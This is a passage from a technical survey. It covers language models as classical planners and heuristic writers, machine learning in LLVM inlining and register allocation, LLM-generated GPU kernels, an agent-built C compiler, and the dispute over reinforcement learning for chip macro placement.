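| LAMA | 204 | 204 |
| DecStar | 227 | 227 |
| Scorpion Maidu | 234 | 234 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 161 | 142 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 233 | 203 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 41 more tasks than LAMA and 11 more than Scorpion Maidu, which won the competition's 2023 satisficing track. Two of the three researchers had helped write Scorpion Maidu, so they had little reason to choose a weak baseline. Stronger language models have come out since, and the best of them may solve more tasks.

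The lead depends on the mix of domains. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved all 45 Spanner tasks, while LAMA solved 15. But in Rovers, where vehicles collect samples and send back data, Gemini 3.1 Pro solved only 16 tasks and LAMA solved 34. Using the best of the three planners for each domain would have solved 253 tasks, eight more than Gemini 3.1 Pro, although that choice requires hindsight. Taitler, Alford and colleagues (2024) warn in *The 2023 International Planning Competition* that no year's competition domains represent all planning tasks.

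With random names, Gemini 3.1 Pro still did better than LAMA and almost as well as Scorpion Maidu. Remembered strategies explain little of this success. Its written reasoning showed that it often recognized four of the eight domains from their structure alone, so it could have used remembered strategies there, but its total fell by seven tasks in those four domains and by the same number in the other four.

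Several of the models' plans had more than 200 steps, and one that GPT-5 wrote for a lift problem had 1,729. A long plan doesn't always require much foresight. In Blocksworld, Gemini often put every block on the table and then built the goal towers from scratch, which is always possible but wastes moves. The test counted any valid plan, however long. Corrêa and colleagues say that conventional planners still have a decisive advantage when the plan must be optimal.

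The models' main disadvantage is the computing resources they need. A planner often needs only seconds on one core, while DeepSeek-R1 alone requires more than 1,000 gigabytes of graphics memory. Corrêa and colleagues estimate that the models use orders of magnitude more energy and time, so the models' result does not meet the condition of comparable resources.

### Language models that write heuristics

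The same three researchers had earlier found a way to use a language model with much less computation. In *Classical Planning with LLM-Generated Heuristics* (2025), they gave a model the PDDL domain, two example tasks and some sample code, and asked for a heuristic in Python. They requested 25 candidates per domain, ran each on the training tasks and kept the best. An ordinary greedy search then used it on new tasks without calling the model again and, as in branch and bound, a poor heuristic would only slow the search.

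One heuristic that DeepSeek-R1 wrote for Blocksworld adds 1 for each misplaced block and 2 for every block on top of it. In the four-block task, B is misplaced and has A on top. If A counts as correctly placed because it is already on B, the heuristic's estimate is 3, which is correct, while FF's is 2.

The table gives the number of tasks solved out of 90 in each of eight competition domains. All four heuristics used plain greedy search. The first three ran in Fast Downward, a highly optimized C++ planner, and the last in a slow Python planner written for teaching.

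| Domain | FF | Additive | Weisfeiler-Leman | Written by DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld | 27 | 44 | 72 | 66 |
| Childsnack | 25 | 29 | 31 | 22 |
| Floortile | 12 | 14 | 2 | 4 |
| Miconic | 90 | 90 | 90 | 90 |
| Rovers | 34 | 33 | 37 | 32 |
| Sokoban | 36 | 33 | 38 | 30 |
| Spanner | 30 | 30 | 73 | 70 |
| Transport | 41 | 51 | 28 | 59 |
| Total | 295 | 324 | 371 | 373 |

DeepSeek-R1's heuristics cost about 77 cents per domain. They solved 49 more tasks than the best hand-engineered heuristic, despite running in a slower planner, and roughly matched the Weisfeiler-Leman model. Most of that lead comes from Spanner, a domain whose main difficulty delete relaxation does not capture. Without Spanner, the totals are 294 tasks for the additive heuristic, 298 for the Weisfeiler-Leman model and 303 for DeepSeek-R1. The baselines were also single heuristics in a simple search. Corrêa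 and colleagues did not compare their method with the full LAMA planner, which uses two heuristics and several other techniques.

In some domains, a program can write plans without searching. *GenePlan* (Murray, Dervovic and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to evolve such programs in Python and scored them on plan length. Across eight domains, the programs had an average quality score of 0.91, compared with 0.93 for leading planners with a 30-minute limit. They took half a second per task and cost $1.82 per domain to develop. This only works where a simple strategy exists, and none is known for Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes through a maze.

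The FF heuristic works in any domain, unlike a heuristic written for Blocksworld, which is useless in Spanner. Gestrin and Seipp (2026), in *LLM-Evolved Domain-Independent Heuristics for Symbolic AI Planning*, had language models repeatedly rewrite a C++ heuristic to make it as general as FF. The best heuristic solved 368 of 720 tasks in unseen domains, compared with 352 for the additive heuristic and 350 for FF. They ran the process 18 times and chose which heuristics to highlight partly by their test results, so the 16-task lead is probably somewhat inflated. The winning program was a variant of FF with added penalties, for example when several actions in the relaxed plan change the same variable. It evolved from a heuristic that gives no guidance, so the models had evidently learned FF from their training text.

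### The case for external verifiers

The early failures led Subbarao Kambhampati, a planning researcher who worked on PlanBench, and his colleagues to argue in a 2024 position paper that language models cannot plan or check plans reliably on their own, but are useful for proposing ideas. They recommended a loop in which a model proposes a plan, external verifiers look for errors, and the model revises the plan until the verifiers accept it.

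The newer results contradict much of the argument's premise. A model that solves 231 large tasks with meaningless names can plan, at least in the sense that PlanBench was testing. The recommendation has held up better, because Gemini 3.1 Pro still failed on 115 of the 360 tasks with normal names, and a user without a checker couldn't be sure that a given plan was valid. Checking a plan is easy, since a program only has to apply the actions in order. The frontier study used its checker only for grading and gave the models no chance to correct their mistakes, so it doesn't show how many more tasks they would have solved inside Kambhampati's loop.

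A verifier can also help a model write better code. Pereira, Corrêa and Seipp (2026), in *Property-Guided LLM Program Synthesis for Planning*, asked Gemini 3.1 Pro for heuristics that would lead a planner to the goal if it kept moving to a state with a lower estimate. A verifier followed these moves on the training tasks. If it found a state where no move lowered the estimate, it stopped and sent that state to the model as a counterexample. The model needed 3.4 attempts per domain on average, whereas the earlier method always generated 25 candidates. Evaluating the candidates took about 11 minutes per domain, down from 206 processor-hours.

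Optimal planning needs a stronger guarantee. The standard search algorithm, A*, returns a lowest-cost plan if its heuristic is admissible, meaning that it never overestimates the remaining cost. Testing cannot prove that a heuristic is admissible for tasks of every size. Phung, Drexler and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Evolved Pattern Generators for Optimal Classical Planning*, avoided this problem by having a language model write programs that only choose which facts to keep in simplified versions of a task. Solving a simplified version never costs more than solving the full task, so the heuristic is admissible whatever the programs choose. The programs matched or beat the best baseline in four of seven domains.

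Pereira, Corrêa and colleagues (2026), in *LeanPlan*, let the model write any heuristic it liked, provided that it also wrote a proof of admissibility. A small program inside the proof system Lean checks the proof. For the lift domain Miconic, the model GPT-5.6 Sol came up with

$$h = 2W + R + F,$$

where $W$ is the number of passengers waiting, $R$ is the number riding, and $F$ is the number of other floors that the lift still has to visit. If one passenger is waiting on floor 3 to go to floor 5 and the lift is on floor 1, then $h = 2 + 0 + 2 = 4$. The shortest plan also has four actions: go to 3, let the passenger board, go to 5, let the passenger out. The proof shows that no action lowers $h$ by more than 1 and that $h$ is zero at the goal, so $h$ can never exceed the number of actions remaining.

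LeanPlan solved 281 of 900 tasks from the 2023 learning track, and Scorpion, the leading optimal planner, solved 221, with five minutes of processor time per task. Spanner again accounts for most of the difference, but without it LeanPlan still solved 209 tasks to Scorpion's 191. Scorpion solved more tasks in four of the ten domains. On three new domains that could not have been in the model's public training data, LeanPlan solved 67 tasks and Scorpion solved 51.

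Unlike in the frontier study, both planners had the same time and memory for each test task. But Scorpion is a general-purpose planner, while LeanPlan's heuristics had each been developed for one domain, at an average of 70 minutes and $17.30 per domain. That is a small investment for anyone who solves many tasks of one kind. Jendrik Seipp, who develops Scorpion, co-wrote the *LeanPlan* paper, so the Scorpion baseline was probably not badly configured. Except for *GenePlan*, he also co-wrote every other study described here that tests plans or heuristics from newer language models, so most of this evidence comes from one circle of researchers.

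LeanPlan handles only tasks where the optimal plan is defined as the one with the fewest actions. Its proofs depend on assumptions that the planner checks before each search, and it rejected 3 of the 1,170 test tasks for violating one of them. The guarantee also covers only the PDDL description of a task. The Miconic domain, for example, doesn't limit how many passengers fit in the lift, so a provably optimal plan might be impossible in a real building.

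## Machine learning in compiler optimization

A compiler translates source code into instructions for a processor, and an optimizing compiler also tries to make those instructions run faster or take up less space. Every change it makes must preserve the program's meaning, but no method can decide for every pair of programs whether they always behave alike. Compiler developers therefore write transformations they know to be safe, and researchers have mostly used machine learning to choose among them.

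### The decisions inside a compiler

LLVM, the open-source software behind the C and C++ compiler Clang, first turns source code into an intermediate representation, a simple language between source code and machine code. A series of passes then rewrites the program. One pass might calculate constant expressions in advance, while another deletes code whose result the program never uses. Most of the research on learning concerns four decisions:

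- Inlining replaces a call to a function with a copy of the function's body.
- Register allocation decides which values stay in the processor's registers, its few fastest storage slots. The others go to memory, and the program needs extra instructions to save and reload them.
- Pass order matters because one pass can create work for another. Inlining may reveal that a value is constant, which helps only if the pass that uses constants runs afterwards.
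- A loop schedule sets the order in which nested loops work through their data.

Many of these problems are NP-hard, and compilers make the choices with heuristics.

### One call, inlined or not

Suppose a function that calculates the price of a ticket takes 40 bytes of machine code, 5 of which handle entry and return, and each call to it takes another 10 bytes. Inlining a call replaces those 10 bytes with the 35-byte body, so the calling function grows by 25 bytes. If nothing else uses the ticket function, the compiler can then delete the original 40 bytes, and the program shrinks by 15 bytes overall.

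With 20 calls, inlining them all makes the program 460 bytes larger. But if every call specifies a member, later passes can delete the membership test and the full-price calculation from each copy, leaving perhaps 6 bytes. The 20 copies then take 120 bytes, whereas the calls and the original function took 240.

Inlining also saves a jump and a return each time the call runs, which helps a lot in a loop that runs a million times and hardly at all in code that runs once. It adds the same amount of code in both cases. If the larger program no longer fits in the processor's instruction cache, a small, fast memory for instructions, the whole program may slow down.

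*MLGO* (Trofin, Lin and colleagues, 2021) describes LLVM's hand-written rule for inlining function calls. The compiler estimates how much code inlining a call would add, leaving out instructions that constant arguments would eliminate, and inlines the call if the estimate is below a threshold. Calls that run often get a different threshold from those that rarely run. The decisions interact, because inlining a function into its caller can change whether the caller is small enough to inline elsewhere.

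### A neural network in LLVM's inliner

MLGO, a system developed at Google, replaces the compiler's hand-written rule for inlining function calls with a small neural network when the goal is to reduce code size. The network takes 11 numbers as input, including the sizes of the calling and called functions and the number of constant arguments, and its output determines whether the compiler inlines the call. Trofin and colleagues write that "we replace heuristics, not semantics-preserving code". A poor inlining choice can therefore make a program larger, but the program still works.

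Inlining has no equivalent of strong branching for a network to imitate, so the team used reinforcement learning. The natural reward for inlining a call is the number of bytes saved,

$$S(\text{caller before}) - S(\text{caller after}) + S(\text{deleted function}),$$

where $S$ is size and the last term is zero if the compiler has to keep the function. If the ticket function's only caller was 100 bytes long, the reward is $100 - 125 + 40 = 15$. But the compiler doesn't know the final sizes until later passes have run. The team therefore compiled each file to the end and rewarded the network for the total saving. To speed up training, the network first learned to imitate LLVM's own rule.

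The training data came from 28,000 modules of a Google search application. After about 12 hours of training, the network made that application's code 4.95 percent smaller than LLVM did at its smallest-size setting. A deeper network, trained by randomly varying the weights and moving towards the variations that worked best, reached 5.94 percent but needed about 60 times as much computation. On other software, the savings were up to 7 percent, and they shrank only somewhat after four more months of changes to the software and the compiler. Total compile time rose by about 1 percent, so the time needed to run the network hardly matters here, whereas it was a major obstacle in SAT solving.

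Learning to optimize for speed is harder than learning to optimize for size, because a program's running time is noisy and takes longer to measure than its size, which is exact and repeatable. *MLGO* (Qian and Trofin, 2022) describes a second network, for register allocation. When every register is full, the network picks which value to evict, and training rewarded it for avoiding extra loads and stores. It let Google's datacenter applications handle 0.3 to 1.5 percent more queries per second.

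Google adopted both networks. Trofin's *ML Guided Optimizations ('MLGO')* lists the operating system Fuchsia as a user from around 2020 and Chrome on Android from mid-2022, along with Search and the database Bigtable for register allocation. *Machine Learning Guided Optimizations (MLGO) in LLVM*, by Doerfert, Hosek and colleagues (2022), reports size savings of up to 20 percent. No neural network has had comparable use in leading SAT solvers. But Trofin and colleagues kept the hand-written rule as the default for LLVM's other users, and LLVM's *Machine Learning* documentation lists learned replacements for only these two heuristics.

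### Inlining rules that a language model wrote

*Magellan* (Chen, Novikov et al., 2026) replaces the network with ordinary C++ code. It uses AlphaEvolve, Google DeepMind's tool for evolving programs, to rewrite the inlining rule. A language model writes the rule's logic, and a tuning program sets the numerical constants. Magellan then rebuilds the compiler, compiles a large application with it and returns the result to the model. LLVM still checks that inlining a call is legal before it applies the rule.

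The search began with a rule that never inlined anything. After a day and a half, the evolved rule produced code 5.23 percent smaller than the hand-written rule did. With the tuning program added, the search produced code more than 5 percent smaller in about five hours, partly because the tuner could try new constants without rebuilding the compiler.

On more than ten production programs, the evolved rule saved 8.79 percent on average, compared with 8.52 percent for the neural network Google was using. Because the difference is small and the network was about two years old, the new rule's main advantage is that engineers can read it. It has 143 lines of logic, compared with 2,115 in the hand-written version, which also has to handle speed. The evolved rule readily inlines functions with a single caller, where the compiler can delete the original, as in the ticket example. LLVM's rule was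 meant to save space by inlining less.

Improving speed took several attempts. The first run used Gemini 2.5 Pro and started from a never-inline rule, and its best result was 2.4 percent slower than LLVM's rule. Gemini 3 Pro started from the same never-inline rule and failed to beat LLVM's in about a week. When it started from the best rule Gemini 2.5 Pro had found, it beat LLVM's by 0.61 percent.

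The baseline was strong because the compiler also used data from earlier runs of the program and optimized across files. But the gain on other software could be smaller, because the benchmark was Clang, the same program used to guide the search. In register allocation, the best rule gave every value the same priority. It was 0.15 percent worse than the hand-written rule, which Chen and colleagues count as a match.

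### Searching for a pass order

A compiler with 100 optional passes can run $10^{20}$ sequences of ten passes, counting those that repeat a pass. An autotuner compiles the program with some of these sequences and keeps the best. CompilerGym, which Chris Cummins and colleagues released in 2021, turned this search into a reinforcement learning task. An agent picks a pass, a real compiler applies it, and the agent receives a reward based on the result. Any sequence the agent picks preserves the program's behavior as long as each pass is correct.

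The best sequence of optimizations differs from program to program. For MLGO, Trofin and colleagues rejected automatic tuning of the compiler's existing settings because good values for one program carried over poorly to others, and repeated tuning would complicate everyone's builds. A single network inside the compiler avoids the need to retune for each program.

A language model can instead propose a sequence without a search. Cummins, Seeker and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models for Compiler Optimization*, trained a model with 7 billion parameters to read unoptimized code and output a list of compiler options. In training, it also had to predict the optimized code and the number of instructions before and after, which improved its choices. Its lists led to 3.0 percent fewer instructions than the compiler's own settings, beating two methods that needed thousands of compilations.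 The code it predicted was identical to the compiler's output 70 percent of the time, which is impressive for a language model but too low for a compiler. Because its answer was only a list of options, the real compiler still did the translation.

Meta followed this with LLM Compiler, two models with 7 and 13 billion parameters. According to *Meta Large Language Model Compiler* (2024), their training included 546 billion tokens of LLVM's intermediate representation and assembly code. *Reasoning Beyond Limits* (2025), a survey of language models, reports that the tuned versions achieved 77 percent of the improvement available from an autotuning search. They were much less reliable at writing code themselves. When translating assembly back into LLVM's representation, they passed a round-trip test 45 percent of the time and matched the original exactly 14 percent of the time.

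Several later systems still use a conventional compiler. *Agentic Code Optimization via Compiler-LLM Cooperation* (2026) gives an agent parts of Clang to use as tools. In *HintPilot* (2026), a language model may suggest only compiler hints that preserve the program's meaning. In a small test with Clang, the resulting programs ran 1.56 times as fast as those compiled with -O3, the standard high-speed setting. The test used HumanEval, a set of short programming exercises, where a single hint can affect most of the running time. Magellan's 0.61 percent gain on a large program is a better guide to how much big, well-tuned software can still improve. Researchers also still use reinforcement learning, for example in *WarmTuner* (2026), which gives an autotuner a starting point suited to each program.

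### Compilers for neural networks

Learning has done much better in tensor compilers, which generate code for neural networks. According to Apache TVM's *TVM Unity* (2021), these compilers start with a graph of large operations, such as matrix multiplications, and need a separate low-level program, called a tensor program, for each operation.

The obvious program for multiplying two 1,024 × 1,024 matrices has three nested loops and does about a billion multiplications. It runs faster if the compiler splits the loops so that the program finishes one small block at a time, while that block's data is still in fast memory. If block lengths are powers of two, there are 11 ways to split each loop and $11^3 = 1{,}331$ ways to split all three. The six resulting loops can go in 720 orders, which makes nearly a million combinations. They all give the same answer, apart from rounding, but their speeds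 can differ greatly.

TVM, an open-source tensor compiler, separates the calculation from its schedule and searches for a fast schedule. Timing a million versions would take too long, so a learned cost model predicts which will be fast. The compiler times only the most promising ones on the real chip, and the model learns from the results. *Ansor* (2020), which describes a search method now built into TVM, reports best-case speeds 3.8 times those of hand-written libraries and earlier search tools. By contrast, gains in general-purpose compilers are usually a few percent at most.

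Tensor compilers optimize neural networks, which repeat a limited number of operations on arrays of known sizes, while a C compiler has to accept any program. Timing one operation takes a fraction of a second, whereas Magellan needed about a week to test 100 rounds of inlining rules for speed. A tuned operation may run billions of times, which justifies hours of search, but a programmer who recompiles many times a day won't wait that long. Hand-written code was also easier to beat in tensor compilers, because new chips and operations kept arriving before engineers had spent years tuning for the old ones, whereas LLVM's inliner had already been tuned for years.

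People still defined the search space, so better predictions couldn't help if the fastest program was outside it. In *Phasing out Legacy Components*, a discussion among TVM developers, one contributor writes that schedules made it difficult to describe some newer operations, including FlashAttention, a fast method for a central calculation in language models.

### Language models in place of a compiler

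A language model can write the low-level program directly, without a predefined search space. Costa, Castes and colleagues (2026) tested this in *AI as a Compiler* using Triton, a language for writing kernels, the small programs that run individual operations on a graphics processor. They replaced most of Triton's compiler with GPT-6 Astra, which translated each kernel into PTX, NVIDIA's low-level instruction language. A test program ran each version on random inputs, timed it and returned the results so the model could improve the code.

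They compared the results with Triton kernels that they had first rewritten where possible and tuned for each chip. Across 22 kernels, the model's versions ran at 0.83 to 3.34 times the speed of Triton's. Simple functions ran within about 1 percent of Triton's speed. The largest gain was on a multiplication with one-bit weights, where the model's code unpacked the bits directly into the form the chip's matrix hardware needs, which Triton's compiler doesn't do. The lowest ratio, 0.83, was for 16-bit matrix multiplication on the H100 chip.

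Language models have only recently matched Triton's speed on 16-bit matrix multiplication. In one comparison, GPT-5.4 reached 0.73 times Triton's speed, GPT-5.6 Sol reached 0.97 times, and GPT-6 Astra was the first to match it. Generating a convolution or matrix multiplication kernel costs roughly 5 to 12 dollars, while ordinary compilation costs almost nothing, but the user pays only once.

The model no longer chooses among safe transformations, so it can introduce errors, and random tests can miss them. Costa and colleagues therefore also tried accepting a kernel only if Volta, an existing verification program, could prove it equivalent to the original. The table shows speeds on NVIDIA's B200 chip relative to Triton.

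| Kernel | Passed random tests | Also proved equivalent |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU (a simple function) | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Matrix-vector multiplication | 1.15 | 1.15 |
| Matrix multiplication | 1.03 | 0.24 |
| FlashAttention | 1.37 | 0.78 |
| Convolution | 1.35 | 0.77 |

Verification lagged behind the hardware because Volta did not at first support many of the newest and fastest instructions. After the team added support for them, Volta could verify the unrestricted versions of all but two of the 12 common kernels and six of the ten from recent papers. But the verifier had grown from 42,000 to 60,000 lines, and a mistake in any of them might let a faulty kernel through.

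Engineers disagree about how much of the conventional compiler will survive. Sul and Ré (2026) report in *Retire the Abstractions* that they built a large kernel with agents after deleting an abstraction layer they had needed a year earlier. Klaiber (2026) objects in *LLMs Will Not Replace AI Compilers. They Will Call Them* that a language model uses billions of operations per token to make decisions that a purpose-built algorithm makes in milliseconds. He expects models to operate compilers and write parts of them. TVM's developers, quoted in *Make this forward pass as fast as possible* (Barber, 2026), want to keep a small, stable compiler so that agents don't have to rebuild the same tools for every kernel.

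Costa and colleagues' results fit Klaiber's view better than their title suggests. Their model does the hardest part of compilation, but NVIDIA's software still turns the model's PTX into machine code, and every kernel starts from a working Triton program that defines the correct output. But Klaiber's objection about cost is much weaker for a kernel that runs constantly.

### A C compiler written by Claude agents

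Language models can also write a whole compiler, which then runs as ordinary software. In Anthropic's *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* (February 2026), the researcher Nicholas Carlini describes giving this task to 16 agents running Claude Opus 4.6. The agents wrote 100,000 lines of Rust in two weeks without internet access, at a cost of just under 20,000 dollars. The compiler could build Linux 6.9 for three types of processor and passed 99 percent of most compiler test suites.

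The agents had help from GCC, the established open-source compiler. When they all got stuck on the same bugs while compiling the Linux kernel, Carlini had GCC compile most of the files and the new compiler compile the rest. If the kernel then failed, the problem was in the files the new compiler had compiled, and different agents could look for different bugs. The finished compiler still relied on GCC for one stage of booting Linux on x86 processors, and Carlini used GCC's assembler and linker for his demonstration.

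Willison reports in *The Claude C Compiler* that Chris Lattner, who created LLVM, reviewed the compiler's code and called it a "competent textbook implementation". Carlini says that even with every optimization on, the compiler's output was less efficient than GCC's with every optimization off.

Chips and Cheese's *Embracing AI with Claude's C Compiler*, a satirical article with detailed measurements, compared the Claude-written compiler with GCC on eight C programs from the standard benchmark SPEC CPU2017. Programs built with Claude's compiler ran at less than 30 percent of the speed of GCC's on average, and one crashed on an Arm processor. For one array access in a simple loop, GCC used a single instruction, while Claude's compiler used a chain of nine, some of which moved values between registers or to memory and back.

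harshanu.space's *CCC vs GCC* tested both compilers on the database SQLite, using identical machines. A summary titled *Source* (2026) reports slowdowns of 737 to 158,000 times and attributes them mainly to poor register allocation, which sends values to memory unnecessarily. That can plausibly make a program several times slower, but a factor of 158,000 suggests that something else was wrong too.

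Carlini tried hard to remove the compiler's limitations but found that new features and fixes often broke working code. Stronger models have come out since, and the progress on graphics kernels between GPT-5.4 and GPT-6 Astra suggests that a new attempt would do better. A C compiler would still be a harder test than the kernels, because it has to produce fast code for programs its developers have never seen, without a language model to tune each one.

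## Reinforcement learning for chip placement

A compiler can measure exactly how many bytes an inlining decision saved, which gave Google's MLGO network a clear reward. Chip designers, by contrast, find out how good a layout is only after other software has finished the design, so a learning method has to train on a quick estimate instead. In 2021, Google researchers reported that reinforcement learning with such an estimate had matched or beaten human designers, and chip-design researchers have argued about the result ever since.

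### Macros, nets and wirelength

A large chip design can contain millions of standard cells, small circuits that do simple jobs such as logical operations. It may also have a few hundred macros, large blocks such as memories. Macro placement means choosing positions for the macros on the chip's canvas. The macros must not overlap, and their positions determine how much room the standard cells have. Software then places the standard cells, distributes the clock signal and routes the wires.

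The wires connect groups of pins called nets. Before the routes exist, designers estimate the length of a net by its half-perimeter wirelength (HPWL), the width plus the height of the smallest rectangle that contains all its pins:

$$\text{HPWL} = \left(\max_i x_i - \min_i x_i\right) + \left(\max_i y_i - \min_i y_i\right).$$

Suppose a net joins a processor core with a pin at (1, 2), a memory with a pin at (4, 6) and a controller with a pin at (6, 3). The smallest rectangle containing these pins is 5 units wide and 4 high, so the HPWL is 9. Moving the controller two units to the left cuts the width to 3 and the HPWL to 7. But if shortening many nets puts their blocks close together, there may not be enough room for all the wires, and some will need detours.

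The finished chip also has to be fast enough. If the clock ticks every nanosecond and three signals take 0.9, 1.1 and 1.3 nanoseconds, the slowest signal misses its deadline by 0.3 nanoseconds, and the two late signals miss by a total of 0.4. Designers call these figures the worst negative slack and the total negative slack. Both are noisy because a few slow paths can determine them, and a small change to the macros can alter those paths a lot.

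### Older ways to place macros

Simulated annealing starts with a layout and repeatedly tries a small random change, such as swapping two macros. It keeps every change that lowers the cost, and keeps a change that raises the cost by $\Delta$ with probability $e^{-\Delta/T}$, where the "temperature" $T$ falls slowly during the run. For example, it keeps 37 percent of changes that add 0.005 to the cost when $T = 0.005$, but less than 1 percent of them when $T = 0.001$. The search can therefore move away from a poor layout early on and stay near a good one later.

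Igor Markov, a placement researcher who became the best-known critic of Google's method, writes in *The False Dawn* (2023) that annealing dominated the field until the mid-1990s. It does well on layouts with up to about 100,000 movable components but is slow on larger ones. For roughly the next ten years, he writes, the leading programs split the circuit into tightly connected parts and gave each part its own region.

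Analytical placers became dominant in the 2000s. They replace half-perimeter wirelength (HPWL) with a smooth approximation and move all the components at once in the direction that reduces it. RePlAce, from the University of California, San Diego, treats the components as electric charges that repel each other, which stops them from piling up in the middle.

Companies can also buy a placer such as Cadence's Concurrent Macro Placer, which places macros and standard cells together. It has been part of Cadence's chip-design software since 2019. Human designers still place macros by hand.

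### How Google's method works

Google's method divides the canvas into a grid and groups the standard cells into several hundred clusters, so that there are fewer objects to handle. A graph neural network processes the blocks and their connections, and the policy built on it chooses a grid cell for one macro at a time. When all the macros are in place, a simpler program positions the clusters by treating the nets as springs. The software then computes a score called the proxy cost, which Cheng, Kahng and colleagues (2023), in *Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement*, give as

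$$\text{proxy cost} = \text{wirelength} + 0.5 \times \text{density} + 0.5 \times \text{congestion}.$$

Wirelength here is the average HPWL of a net divided by the sum of the canvas's width and height. On a canvas 10 units square, the three-pin net above contributes 9/20, or 0.45. Density is the average fullness of the fullest tenth of the grid cells. Congestion is the average demand for wiring space over the most crowded 5 percent of measurements. The formula does not measure timing or power.

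The reward is the negative proxy cost, and the policy receives it only after placing the last macro. On Ariane, an open-source processor core with 133 macros, the policy has to learn from a single number which of its placements were good. It therefore places the same chip many times, improving as it repeats the task.

The policy can train on other chips before it places a new one. This pre-training is the method's main attraction, because an annealer learns nothing from the chips it has already placed. Goldie, Mirhoseini and Dean (2024), three of the method's developers, report in *That Chip Has Sailed* that on Ariane a policy without pre-training needed 48 hours to approach the quality that a pre-trained one reached in six. The pre-trained policy continues to train on the new chip, unlike the branching networks in integer programming solvers, whose weights stay fixed during the search.

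### The Nature paper and a dissenting study inside Google

Azalia Mirhoseini, Anna Goldie and colleagues published the method in *Nature* in June 2021. They wrote that it took under six hours to produce layouts "superior or comparable to those produced by humans in all key metrics". They also reported better results than RePlAce and simulated annealing. The main comparison covered five blocks of the TPU, Google's specialized AI chip, after pre-training on 20 others.

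In January 2022 Google published code as Circuit Training, with Ariane as the test chip. In August 2024 it added a policy pre-trained on 20 TPU blocks and renamed the software AlphaChip, now the usual name for the method. Google did not release the TPU blocks themselves.

A second group at Google had meanwhile written a paper known as "Stronger Baselines". According to Markov, whom Goldie and colleagues identify as one of its authors, the group gave the annealer two more kinds of move and a better starting layout. The group tested it on 20 TPU blocks and 17 public circuits from IBM. With the same objective and equal computing resources, the improved annealer typically beat reinforcement learning in less time, and pre-training made little difference.

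Google declined to publish the paper. Goldie and colleagues say that an internal committee found that the paper's experiments did not support its conclusions. They also say they gave the committee short scripts with which reinforcement learning beat the stronger annealer. Outsiders cannot check either side's TPU results, but the IBM circuits are public.

### The first tests on public chips

Cheng and colleagues at the University of California, San Diego, ran Google's released code on three open-source designs: Ariane, the four-core processor BlackParrot, with 220 macros, and the many-core cluster MemPool Group, with 324. They prepared each design for 45- and 12-nanometre manufacturing and finished every layout with Cadence's tools to measure wire length, power and timing as well as the proxy cost.

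Annealing reached a lower proxy cost than Google's code in four of the six cases and produced shorter routed wires in five. Google's code had better total negative slack in four. On BlackParrot and MemPool Group, human designers did better than Google's code on the measurements of the finished chip.

Google's code did better against RePlAce, with a lower proxy cost in all four cases where RePlAce ran successfully, but RePlAce produced shorter routed wires in three of them. On each of the 17 IBM circuits, RePlAce had the lowest proxy cost and Google's code had the highest. Proxy cost averaged 1.46 for RePlAce, 2.13 for annealing and 2.43 for Google's code.

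The IBM circuits have many macros of different sizes, which may explain part of this gap. Google's method places macros at the centres of grid cells, which spreads out small macros and lengthens the wires between them. Markov gives an example from "Stronger Baselines" in which the wirelength was 60 percent higher than with RePlAce. Ariane's macros are all the same size, and it is also an easy chip in general. When Cheng and colleagues randomly shuffled same-sized macros in a finished layout, Ariane's wires grew by 16 percent and BlackParrot's by 34 percent. The design software could not complete the shuffled MemPool Group layouts.

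### Google's objections and a second round of tests

Goldie and colleagues replied that the San Diego team had not run their method as described in *Nature*. The team then repeated and extended its work in *An Updated Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement* (Cheng, Kahng and colleagues, 2025), which a journal accepted that December. The new tests directly addressed most of the objections.

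The most serious objection was that the method had not been pre-trained, which Goldie and colleagues compared to testing AlphaGo before it had seen a game of Go. The San Diego team had followed Google's instructions for Ariane, which said that training from scratch gave results comparable to or better than those in *Nature*. In the new tests, the team started from Google's own pre-trained policy. On BlackParrot and MemPool Group, wherever both runs finished, the proxy cost was 8 to 15 percent lower than with training from scratch. On the 45-nanometre BlackParrot, pre-training cut the routed wire from 48 metres to 33. The objection was therefore justified, and the method could probably do better on large chips than the 2023 tests showed.

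On Ariane, however, pre-trained policies took about as long to reach a good layout as policies trained from scratch, whereas Google researchers had reported that pre-training made this five times faster. The San Diego team also pre-trained its own policies on altered copies of the target chip, and these did worse than Google's.

Goldie and colleagues also complained that the 2023 tests used less computing power than the *Nature* work, with 26 programs collecting training experience instead of 512, and 8 graphics processors instead of 16. The new tests used 256 collectors and kept 8 graphics processors, but matched the batch size in *Nature*. Google's engineers had described batch size as the main reason for using several processors. Google's follow-up work suggests that extra collectors speed up training without improving the final layout.

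Several of the 2023 training runs had also stopped before the policy finished improving. Cheng and colleagues doubled the recommended amount of training and restarted runs that failed. Even with the same chip, machine and random seed, one run could succeed and the next collapse.

The choice of chips also mattered, because all of Google's work is at 7 nanometres or below, where wiring gets congested more easily. The new tests added an open 7-nanometre technology and Google's own version of Ariane. On Google's Ariane, the San Diego team's run of AlphaChip reached a proxy cost of 0.761, better than the 0.787 in Google's published example, so the team had evidently set up the software correctly. Annealing reached 0.750, with an estimated wirelength 14 percent lower.

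The last technical dispute concerned how Google's code groups the standard cells. It uses rough positions from commercial software, a step that the *Nature* paper did not mention. In 2023 tests on Ariane, the real positions gave wires 7 to 10 percent shorter than meaningless ones did. Goldie and colleagues called this test contrived, because putting every component on the same spot produces absurd clusters. When they skipped the step on a TPU block, the wirelength hardly changed. The updated tests, on a newer version of the code, also showed no benefit from the commercial positions. The omission made the work harder to reproduce, but the step probably does not explain the method's results.

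### Results with pre-training

The annealer also improved between the two rounds. It now ran 80 searches in parallel and stopped them nine times to replace them all with copies of the best eight. The new version used a quarter as many processor threads as before and lowered the proxy cost by up to 26 percent.

Across three chips and three technologies, annealing had a lower proxy cost than AlphaChip in six of nine cases and shorter routed wires in seven. AlphaChip had better total negative slack in five cases according to the results table, though the researchers counted six. The table shows the 7-nanometre version of MemPool Group, the largest of the three chips and one on which AlphaChip had the lowest proxy cost.

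| Method | Proxy cost | Routed wire (metres) | Power (milliwatts) | Total negative slack (nanoseconds) | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaChip | 1.063 | 27.2 | 1,402 | −629 | 113 hours |
| Simulated annealing | 1.139 | 26.9 | 1,402 | −941 | 10 hours |
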